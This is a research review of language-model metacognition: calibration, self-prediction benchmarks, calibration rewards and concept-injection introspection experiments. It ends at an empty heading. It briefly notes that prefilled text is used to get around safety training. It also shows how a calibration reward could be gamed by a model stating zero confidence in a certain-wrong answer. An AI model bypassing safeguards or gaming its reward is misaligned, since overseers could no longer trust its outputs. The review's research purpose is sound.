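In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied whether a model can judge if its proposed answer is right, and whether it can predict from a question alone if it will answer correctly. They tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and nearly all their experiments used models without post-training.

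The models judged a proposed answer by estimating P(True), the probability that it is correct. Larger models were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. Their ability to check answers seemed to improve faster with size than their ability to produce them. Models also judged an answer better when they were first shown several of their other attempts at the same question.

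The results depended on the question format. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were close to their actual accuracy. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell considerably. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings looked poorly calibrated at first, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this. Changing the temperature only rescales the scores, so the training had apparently distorted the probabilities more than the underlying information about which answers were likely to be correct.

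The models needed training to predict success before answering. Kadavath and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". A model trained only on trivia could partly tell which arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions it would get right, but its estimates on those questions were poorly calibrated. The estimates rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a useful hint.

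The researchers acknowledged that a model could do all this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, they compared two models of similar ability that had different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery has 524 questions in six tasks, and 20 models took it, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five of the tasks, the model kept or withdrew each answer. Its withdraw delta is the percentage of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the percentage of its right answers that it withdrew.

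| Model | Accuracy rank among 19 models | Average withdraw delta, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3 80B Think | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 5.1 |

Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 points. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1, which the ranking leaves out, withdrew 91 to 99 per cent of its answers, though it got every question right on four of the five tasks.

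The correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta was 0.16, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated, although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted. Users can therefore learn little from an accuracy leaderboard about which model will flag its own mistakes.

The individual scores are less certain than they appear in the table, because accurate models make few errors. On an 88-question task about comparing quantities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points, but its accuracy was 97.7 per cent, so it gave only two wrong answers. If the average counts each task equally, those two answers account for almost half of its leading score. Each model was also given each question only once.

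Six questions in a task about invented words each had a tempting wrong answer. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was correct.

In this battery, larger models were not consistently better at monitoring themselves. On the task designed to measure calibration, the delta rose with size from 17.1 to 27.7 points in the GPT-5.4 family, stayed flat in Google's Gemma family and fell from 30.1 to 11.2 in Qwen. The largest Qwen model was a specialised coding model, so size was not the only difference in that family.

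### Confidence ratings and stated risks

Servajean and Servajean collected enough data to estimate how much of the information behind a model's answer is also reflected in its confidence rating. In three separate tasks, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

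The ratings were useful but never optimal, with M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90, where 1 would mean that they reflected all the available information. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek by 0.16 on the first task and 0.21 on the second, but no better than Mistral on the first.

Putting confidence into words may cause part of the loss. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, M-ratios were about 0.85 to 1.05 in a study that took confidence from token probabilities and about 0.62 to 0.92 in one that used stated ratings. The two studies used different models and questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

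In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the model that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong, instead of asking for its confidence. They then measured how far its decision criterion moved. GPT-5's criterion moved more than 0.6 standard deviations in the safe direction in every task. A hypothetical model with a d′ of 2 and no initial bias would give the risky answer in 84 per cent of the cases that call for it and in 16 per cent of the others. Moving its criterion by 0.6 would reduce the wrong uses to 5 per cent, but also the correct ones to 66 per cent.

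A model that became cautious by dropping the risky answer at random would have a lower d′, but d′ showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. The models had mostly switched their answers on sentences where the evidence was weak, so their decisions took account of uncertainty even though nobody had asked them to report it. They could have done this by weighing the evidence differently, without representing their own uncertainty.

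### Knowledge of oneself or of hard questions

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for judgements that fit one model and not the others, to separate self-knowledge from a sense of which questions are hard for all models. They define individuated metacognition as a model's capacity to assess its own ability on a particular question without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared by all models can explain.

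Researchers asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model replied yes or no, and the researchers separately recorded whether it answered correctly.

Ordinary correlations can understate agreement between such replies. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one replies yes to the easiest 90 and the other to the easiest 10. The correlation between their replies is 0.11. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a continuous hidden signal and replies yes when the signal passes that model's threshold. The method estimates the correlation between the hidden signals, which is 1 in this example.

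When the researchers used questions from SQuAD without the Wikipedia passages they were about, one shared factor accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in these signals. The models largely agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes. Results on the other knowledge benchmarks were similar, though less clear-cut. In mathematics and programming there was no single scale of difficulty, and the data violated the method's assumptions.

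The models might still know something about themselves in the variation that remains. To find out, Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs. For models A and B, they calculated two numbers on each question:

c = confidence(A) − confidence(B)

p = correctness(A) − correctness(B)

A model's reply when asked whether it can answer a question counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong more often than the reverse. Kendall's τ measures how well the replies match the correctness of the answers across questions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

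For comparison, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping each reply paired with that model's own result. This preserves how well each model's confidence predicts its success, but removes any similarity between models that comes from facing the same questions. On most benchmarks, τ was much higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, so most of each model's apparent self-knowledge came from responding to the same difficulties as the other models.

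A small positive τ remained, but differences in overall ability could explain it. If A is stronger than B and also answers yes more often, c and p will tend to agree even if neither model can distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

The exception was pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, which had a median τ of 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, many reasoning models solved it and then said yes or no. Moran and Whiting don't count this as individuated metacognition, because the model is testing its ability by solving the problem.

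The shared signal often predicted a model's correct answers better than the model's own replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average of all the models' replies had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for its own replies averaged over 20 samples. The group average did better in six of seven such comparisons and almost the same in the other. Averaging over many models also cancels out random errors, so this advantage doesn't by itself show a lack of self-knowledge.

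On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that counted words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in the models' reasoning about whether they could answer did better than the models' own replies. The words evidently contained information that the models didn't use in their final replies. But the classifier had learned from examples marked right or wrong, feedback the models had not received.

### What can be said against this result

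When replies are limited to yes or no, a model that is 55 per cent sure and one that is 95 per cent sure both say yes, so the comparison treats them as equally confident. It could therefore miss self-knowledge that is specific to each model. Moran and Whiting avoided numerical ratings because models from different companies use rating scales differently, which would have distorted comparisons between them.

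The definition is also strict. In Nelson and Narens's account, people judge a memory by retrieving it and inspecting the copy, and many such judgements would count as attempts under Moran and Whiting's rule. A user who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem may not care that it tried the problem first. But the attempt takes time and tokens, so it is a poor way to decide which of several models should receive the question.

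The result also doesn't rule out that the models contain information specific to each of them. On factual questions, Ashuach and colleagues' probes did modestly better when they read a model's own activations than when they read another model's. Both findings can be true if the information is present but has little influence on what the model says. Still, for the models tested, if one model claims it can answer and another doesn't, the claim is weak evidence that the first is the better choice.

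It also changes how to interpret results from the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery. A model can earn a high withdraw delta by withdrawing answers to questions that are hard for every model, and Cacioli did not compare the model's decisions with an outsider's predictions. The two studies also differ in timing. In the battery, models judged each answer after giving it, when they could inspect it for mistakes.

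### Inferring confidence from choices

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses two games to test models without asking them about their confidence. The games adapt an approach from research on metacognition in animals. Animals can't rate their confidence, so researchers design tasks in which an animal gains by acting on its uncertainty.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. It scores best by passing only the questions it would get wrong. In the Second Chance Game, the model learns that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but can't see that answer. If it just answers again, it will probably repeat the mistake, so it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else.

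Liu and colleagues report that models could sometimes predict their own answers and use that knowledge, and could act on their confidence on both factual and reasoning questions. Cacioli summarises the evidence for metacognition as limited and dependent on context.

Moran and Whiting's challenge applies differently to the two games. A model could do well in the Delegate Game by delegating questions that are hard for everyone. Knowing that a question is hard doesn't help in the Second Chance Game, because the model needs to know which answer it gave. But if most models make the same mistake, a model could avoid its own earlier answer by avoiding the most common one. A stronger test would use questions on which models usually give different answers, and check whether each model predicts its own answer better than other models can predict it.

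### Whether reasoning improves self-assessment

Studies disagree about whether more reasoning helps models judge their own answers. Moran and Whiting report that Podolak and Verma (2025) and Yoon and colleagues (2025) both found that reasoning models gave more accurate confidence estimates when they reasoned more first. But Liu and colleagues report that Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Small models that had learned from a larger model's reasoning also became worse at telling them apart.

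Part of the conflict comes from the tasks. When a model can attempt a problem while deciding how confident to be, more reasoning gives it more evidence. Moran and Whiting found this on MATH, and it may explain the results of Podolak and Verma and of Yoon and colleagues. Sha and colleagues used only tasks about manipulating digits. If reasoning removes the errors that are easy to catch, the remaining errors will be ones the model's own checking missed, and they may look just like right answers. A model could then become more accurate but worse at spotting its remaining mistakes.

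How well a model appears to judge its answers also depends on the measure. In the Cacioli battery, Qwen 3 80B had an average withdraw delta of 29.5 points in its ordinary version and 1.5 in its reasoning version, which kept almost all its answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew almost all of its answers. Keeping or withdrawing almost every answer can by itself bring the delta close to zero, so a graded rating might have shown that these models still ranked their answers well. Cacioli suggests that long reasoning raises enough doubts that R1 withdraws answers as a rule.

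Reasoning therefore seems to help most when it is an attempt to solve the problem. There is little evidence that it gives a model better access to its own knowledge before an attempt.

### Forecasting success on longer tasks

Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent can't easily rehearse a task that takes hours, so it has to forecast its success without a trial run. A small error in its estimate of how often it gets a step right can make the forecast badly wrong. An agent that believes it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time should expect to finish a 50-step task without an error 61 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 97 per cent, it will do so only 22 per cent of the time.

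Barkan and colleagues tested how well models predict their own success. Liu and colleagues report that leading models did so better than chance, but that their predictions did not improve as the models became familiar with a task. Reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models. In agent settings, overconfidence led to poor decisions about what to attempt.

Models don't reliably correct their confidence based on experience during a task. Liu and colleagues describe work by Cash and colleagues in which models struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed. Cash and colleagues did not find this limitation in people. When models debated each other, their confidence rose as the debate went on, and both sides were sometimes so sure of winning that they couldn't both be right.

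The sixth task in the Cacioli battery tested a simpler forecast: whether to ask for help. Before answering, a model could go ahead for full credit if it was right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. If p is its chance of being right alone and h its chance with a hint, the expected scores are

answer directly: p; take a hint: h/2; decline: 1/4

With a perfect hint available, a model should answer directly only when p is above one half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time and scored 0.91 out of 1, so it was right about nine times in ten. Taking a perfect hint on exactly the questions it got wrong would have raised its score by no more than about 0.05, so answering directly was nearly always the sensible choice. Cacioli treats the high rate of direct answers as a sign that the model monitors its answers afterwards but doesn't regulate its choices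 beforehand, but these questions were too easy to reveal much about the model's forecasts.

### Recognising unanswerable medical questions

In medicine, a confident wrong answer can cause harm, and a good doctor knows when to refer a patient. Ordinary medical examinations don't test whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge, because every question has a right answer among the options. A model can score well without having to detect that information is missing or that a question makes no sense.

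Griot and colleagues (2025) created a test called MetaMedQA to fill this gap. As Liu and colleagues describe it, some of its multiple-choice questions are about fictional concepts, some are malformed and some have altered answers, so the model has to recognise that it can't know the answer or that none of the usual options is right. Griot and colleagues, like other researchers, found that models lacked this awareness of their limits. Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar test, in which replacing an option with "none of the above" made models less accurate and less well calibrated.

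These results show that a high examination score is poor evidence that a model will recognise a case it can't handle, though they don't show that models know little medicine. They date from 2025, and newer models may perform differently.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common ways of training and testing models encourage them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero.

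A penalty for errors would change this. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns

p − k(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores 0. If a model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75 per cent.

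Moran and Whiting point out that reinforcement learning on checkable answers creates the same incentive, because it rewards neither a hedge nor a confident error. They suggest that such training may favour working through a problem over developing a sense of whether the model could solve it.

Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One simple reward combines correctness with the Brier score. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence,

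reward = a − (c − a)²

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

The model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly, setting c equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The p² term also favours the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

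Several groups have tried similar rewards. Liu and colleagues report that adding a reward for metacognitive accuracy consistently improved the match between how uncertain models were and how uncertain they sounded. Such models express their uncertainty more honestly, but they may still be uncertain about the wrong things. A reward for calibration can also teach a model to report its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like Model A in the earlier example.

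### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Better confidence estimates on a test don't show what a model has learned. To investigate what models learn, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weights models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They tested the models on topics left out of the training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

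The correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Some of this gain may come from a change in method, because the models stated their confidence in words before training, while a probe on their activations measured it afterward.

The predictions could track either of two things. One is accuracy, measured as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other is output consistency, or how strongly the model favours one option over the rest:

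consistency = 1 − H/log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option a probability of 1. If a model gives 97 per cent to one of four options and 1 per cent to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

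On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own success correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The arithmetic test was much closer to its training questions than the medical test was to its own. To check whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every subject. When models that had learned to predict their accuracy in arithmetic were given science or medicine questions, their predictions tracked consistency instead. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

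Consistency therefore transferred to new subjects, and it also appeared earlier in training. Knowledge of actual accuracy came later and applied mainly to questions like those the model had practised on. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks but lost its calibration there. Such training can help a model flag answers on which it wavers, but not errors that it makes firmly in an unfamiliar subject, which are the hardest for a doctor using the model to catch.

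Yax and colleagues liken tracking accuracy to what an outside observer knows after watching the model answer many similar questions. They call tracking consistency a form of first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. The probe still tracked consistency when they moved it to the middle of the network, so it was not just reading the finished answer from the last layer.

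The training complicates the idea that the model reads its own state. The added weights left the network unable to answer questions, so a modified copy was predicting the behaviour of the original. Yax and colleagues also did not test whether a different model could predict the original's consistency just as well, which it might if models tend to be inconsistent on the same questions.

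## Experiments that plant a concept inside a model and ask whether it notices

In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it notices anything. The prompt doesn't mention bread. Because the researchers chose the concept, they can check the model's answer against it. When a model says how sure it is, they have no separate record of the internal state it is supposed to be describing.

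### How an injection works

Lindsey introduced the method in October 2025. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then did the same with other words and subtracted their average:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common, such as the fact that the model is about to describe something.

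In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the software adds the vector at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + α · v(bread)

Here α is the strength of the injection. Control trials use the same prompt with nothing added. They are essential, because a model that always claimed to detect a thought would be right on every injection trial. The useful measure is the difference between the two rates:

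discrimination = P(yes | injection) − P(yes | no injection)

The model usually reports nothing when the injection is weak, but a very strong injection makes the concept take over the reply or turns it into gibberish. Researchers therefore try many layers and strengths. The rates they report often come from the best combination, so they reflect the model's peak performance rather than its average.

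### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1, on 50 concepts. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model learned about the injection by reading its own words. In one such reply, the model said it detected nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then remarked that this was odd.

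At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, where nothing had been injected. Most injections still went unreported, including some that clearly affected the reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

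To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about bread, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials, which counts against that explanation. The ability depended on the prompt specifying what to look for. When the prompt only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

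The size of the injection doesn't fully explain detection. Opus 4.1 reported random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. However, the model detected the subtraction of a concept vector, at a suitable strength, about as often as the addition of one. The words the model then claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. A model might therefore notice an injection without having any information about its content.

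### Thoughts, text and intentions

The vectors come from activations that a written word produced, so an injection might make the model misread its prompt. To check this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept over the tokens of a sentence and asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All nine models did both well above chance, so the injection had not overwritten the text. The result is weaker evidence of introspection, because different attention heads could retrieve the word and the sentence. Opus models also did much worse when the prompt did not tell them to answer immediately.

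A third experiment tested whether models use their earlier states without being told to look for anything. Lindsey asked models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply, writing an unrelated word such as "bread" on the model's behalf. When asked whether they had meant to say the word, models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for bread over the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. It sometimes invented a reason for having said it, much as Johansson and colleagues' participants explained choices they had not made.

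The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so a model that only reread the text would have given the same answers in both cases. Injecting a different concept had less effect, and injecting bread after the prefilled word did not reduce the apologies. The answer therefore depended on activations from before the word appeared, so a model can draw on an earlier internal state when answering whether it intended a word. There was no such evidence for the model that explains its choice of hotel ten messages later.

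The mechanism may be narrow, however. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the prefilled word with what the model was likely to say. Such a check would be useful because people use prefilled text to get around safety training. Injections worked best in this experiment at a layer just over halfway through the model, where they had little effect in the detection test, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

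The fourth experiment was about control. The model had to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Lindsey measured how closely its activations h pointed in the direction of the concept's vector v:

similarity = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

In all nine models, the similarity was higher when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about them had almost the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded by the final layer, whereas in the older Claude 3 models it persisted, as if they were closer to outputting the word. Lindsey points out that this control may not require introspection, since paying more attention to a word in the prompt could produce it.

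### Noticing without naming

In the detection test, Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored noticing and naming separately. They used 821 concepts and two large open-weights models:

| Model | Detected an injection, by layer | Also named the concept, by layer | False alarms |
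|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates exclude incoherent replies, which were common at high strengths. There were also few control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials.

When the models guessed wrongly, they were apparently falling back on typical nouns. A model that could partly read the injected concept should sometimes guess something close, such as "cake" for bread, but 75 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

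In another experiment, the researchers wrote the concept word into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" where it would normally have said "Ok". Qwen then named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often, and its detection rate rose by up to 11.4 points. The change caused no false alarms in control trials, so an odd word in the transcript was not enough to make the models claim an injection.

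The injection normally continues while the model writes, which makes the model more likely to name the concept whether or not it has recognised anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection changed little, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. These results fit the explanation that the model detects a disturbance at once but names the right concept only if the continuing injection eventually makes it produce the word.

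Correctly naming the planted concept is therefore weaker evidence of introspection than it looks. Lindsey largely accepts this, finding it unsurprising that a model influenced by a concept talks about it, and thinks the model's noticing is what needs explaining. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the model really detects that something is unusual but then guesses what it was.

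### A bias towards "yes"

A model might seem to notice an injected concept only because the injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was clearly no, and "yes" answers did not increase. But Godet, an independent researcher, found that injections in Mistral-22B shifted the model towards "yes" by a similar amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether 1 + 1 = 3.

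Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resembled the real one more closely. They asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whether the model felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports at those layers are not good evidence of introspection. With a strong injection at layer 30, where its detection rate peaked, it answered "yes" to the question about hands in 29 per cent of trials and to the one about the cow in 16 per cent. Both rates were below its detection rate at that layer, so a bias towards "yes" explains part of the effect but not all of it.

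Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, also found such a bias and designed a test in which it could not raise accuracy above chance. The model reads ten sentences and has to say which one contains the injected thought. Over ten runs, the researchers move the injection through every position without changing the text, so a model that always names the fourth sentence, or always the strangest one, is right once in ten. Accuracy reached 88 per cent at the best of 77 combinations of layer and injection strength.

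A bias towards "yes" can't produce that result. But the model already knows from the prompt that one of the sentences contains an injection, so the test measures whether it can find the disturbance, not whether it would notice one without being told.

### How much the location task demands

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard it is to find the altered sentence. They trained a probe to identify it from the activation at the position where the model would answer, and compared the probe with the model's own answers. Their version had nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. The model was OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released copies from every stage of its training. With an injection at the first layer, four times as long as a typical activation, the results were:

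| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37 per cent of the time before any training, when the weights were still random. In separate networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues removed the instructions and the question and used an even stronger injection. A probe could still identify the sentence 31.5 per cent of the time just after the list and 21.5 per cent of the time 256 tokens later.

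Even an untrained network leaves such a trace. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones whatever the weights are, so altered tokens change the activations that follow them. When the researchers blocked later positions from attending to the altered sentence, the trace at those positions disappeared. In training, the model learns to connect the trace with the question and turn it into a number.

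Success at this task is poor evidence for a general ability to inspect internal states, because the answer is easy to read from the activations. A correct answer is still an accurate report of something that is not in the text. Rubin and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not use the same features as their probe. The results depended heavily on the setting. With the injection at layer 6, the released model's accuracy was 37.7 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent for the probe.

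Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) disturbed models with Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to the activations, and dropout, which sets some activations to zero at random. Neither disturbance contains a concept. As Rubin and colleagues describe it, OLMo models learned during pretraining to report where the disturbance was. This is hard to explain as a concept biasing the answer, because noise has no associated word. The result supports the view that models can detect a disturbance without identifying its content.

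In contrast, Zou and colleagues' three models did worse than chance at locating random vectors. This may be because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, whereas Rubin and colleagues trained and tested on equal numbers of concept and random vectors. Even in that study, the released model located concepts more accurately than random vectors (43 per cent against 33 per cent) when they were injected at layer 6.

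### Planting the idea through the prompt

A model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is unusual, without distinguishing an altered activation from a strange prompt. In the original design, the unusual trials are exactly those in which the activations were altered. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight", in which they leave the model's activations unchanged but the prompt says "You are obsessed with X" and that everything the model wants to say relates to X.

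When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern. They rarely reported an injection on ordinary control trials and detected a fair share of the real ones. But they also tended to classify the gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced the original result, also failed with three answers. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any kind of intervention.

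For these models, the result rules out the claim that a report of an injection specifically tracks changes to the activations. The reports could still depend on internal states, because a model might answer "yes" after reading the gaslight instruction in the prompt but use an internal signal when the text contains no such cue. Not every irregularity in the text leads a model to report an injection, since Lederman and Mahowald's models did not do so just because an odd word appeared in the transcript.

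Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, just as a person may notice a tune running through her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio. They also expect that developers could train a model to tell the two kinds of intervention apart, but they don't think this alone would show that the model represents its own states. The dispute is then about how the model produces its report, which researchers can examine directly.

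### From the injection to the word "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced the process in Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, separately trained networks that break down a feedforward layer's computation into features that are easier to interpret.

When a concept is injected at layer 37 of 62, features in the next few layers respond to it. There are hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", and different concepts activate different ones. Injecting "granite", for example, activates features for geological terms. Each carrier slightly suppresses a second group of features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates. The gates normally push the model towards "No". When the carriers together suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

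To test this account, Macar and colleagues set the gates back to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They measured naming separately, by starting the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. Correct naming fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so naming relies largely on other parts of the network. They also copied the gates' values from injection trials into runs with no injection, and the model then claimed to detect a thought up to 25 per cent of the time. These results are strong evidence that the gates affect the answer, and they support Lederman and Mahowald's separation of noticing from naming.

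In the same study, Macar and colleagues tested a more specific form of the "yes" objection, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". If there were only one such direction, reversing a vector would reverse its effect. For 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two vectors, A − B, and its opposite, B − A. In 23 per cent of the pairs, both injections triggered detection, which a single direction can't explain. They also ruled out the vector's norm as the explanation. The circuit is therefore more elaborate than the rule that compares a norm with a fixed threshold.

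Whether it represents the model's own state is less clear. Some of the evidence carriers stand for topics such as geology, and others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of subject. Many gates are active in ordinary text just before someone answers no. Together, these features can produce the report "my processing is abnormal", but none of them has to mean that.

Zou and colleagues found a similar division of labour in a task that required both noticing and locating. The model sees ten labelled tokens and has to name the altered one or answer "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't gather evidence from its own reply. Averaged over six sets of labels, the results were:

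| Model | Located the injection | Answered "none" when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The figures in the first column are well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, but they cover only the concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials. False alarms were also common. When the digits that labelled the tokens were in random order, Llama wrongly reported a position on 87 per cent of trials without an injection.

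In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. Zou and colleagues combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the later heads' run in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the position from the middle-layer heads' run in 3 to 5 per cent. Supplying a location did not fully restore the reports if the middle-layer heads behaved as they would without an injection.

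The researchers also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The well-located concepts changed the middle-layer heads' keys only 8 to 22 per cent more than the others did, but they matched the heads' queries 20 to 80 per cent better. A model is therefore more likely to report a disturbance that closely matches its attention heads' queries, which may be why it misses some concepts at strengths where it detects others.

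Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered for detection. The difference probably comes from the tasks. The location task requires moving information from the altered token to the position of the answer, which only attention can do.

### Where the ability comes from

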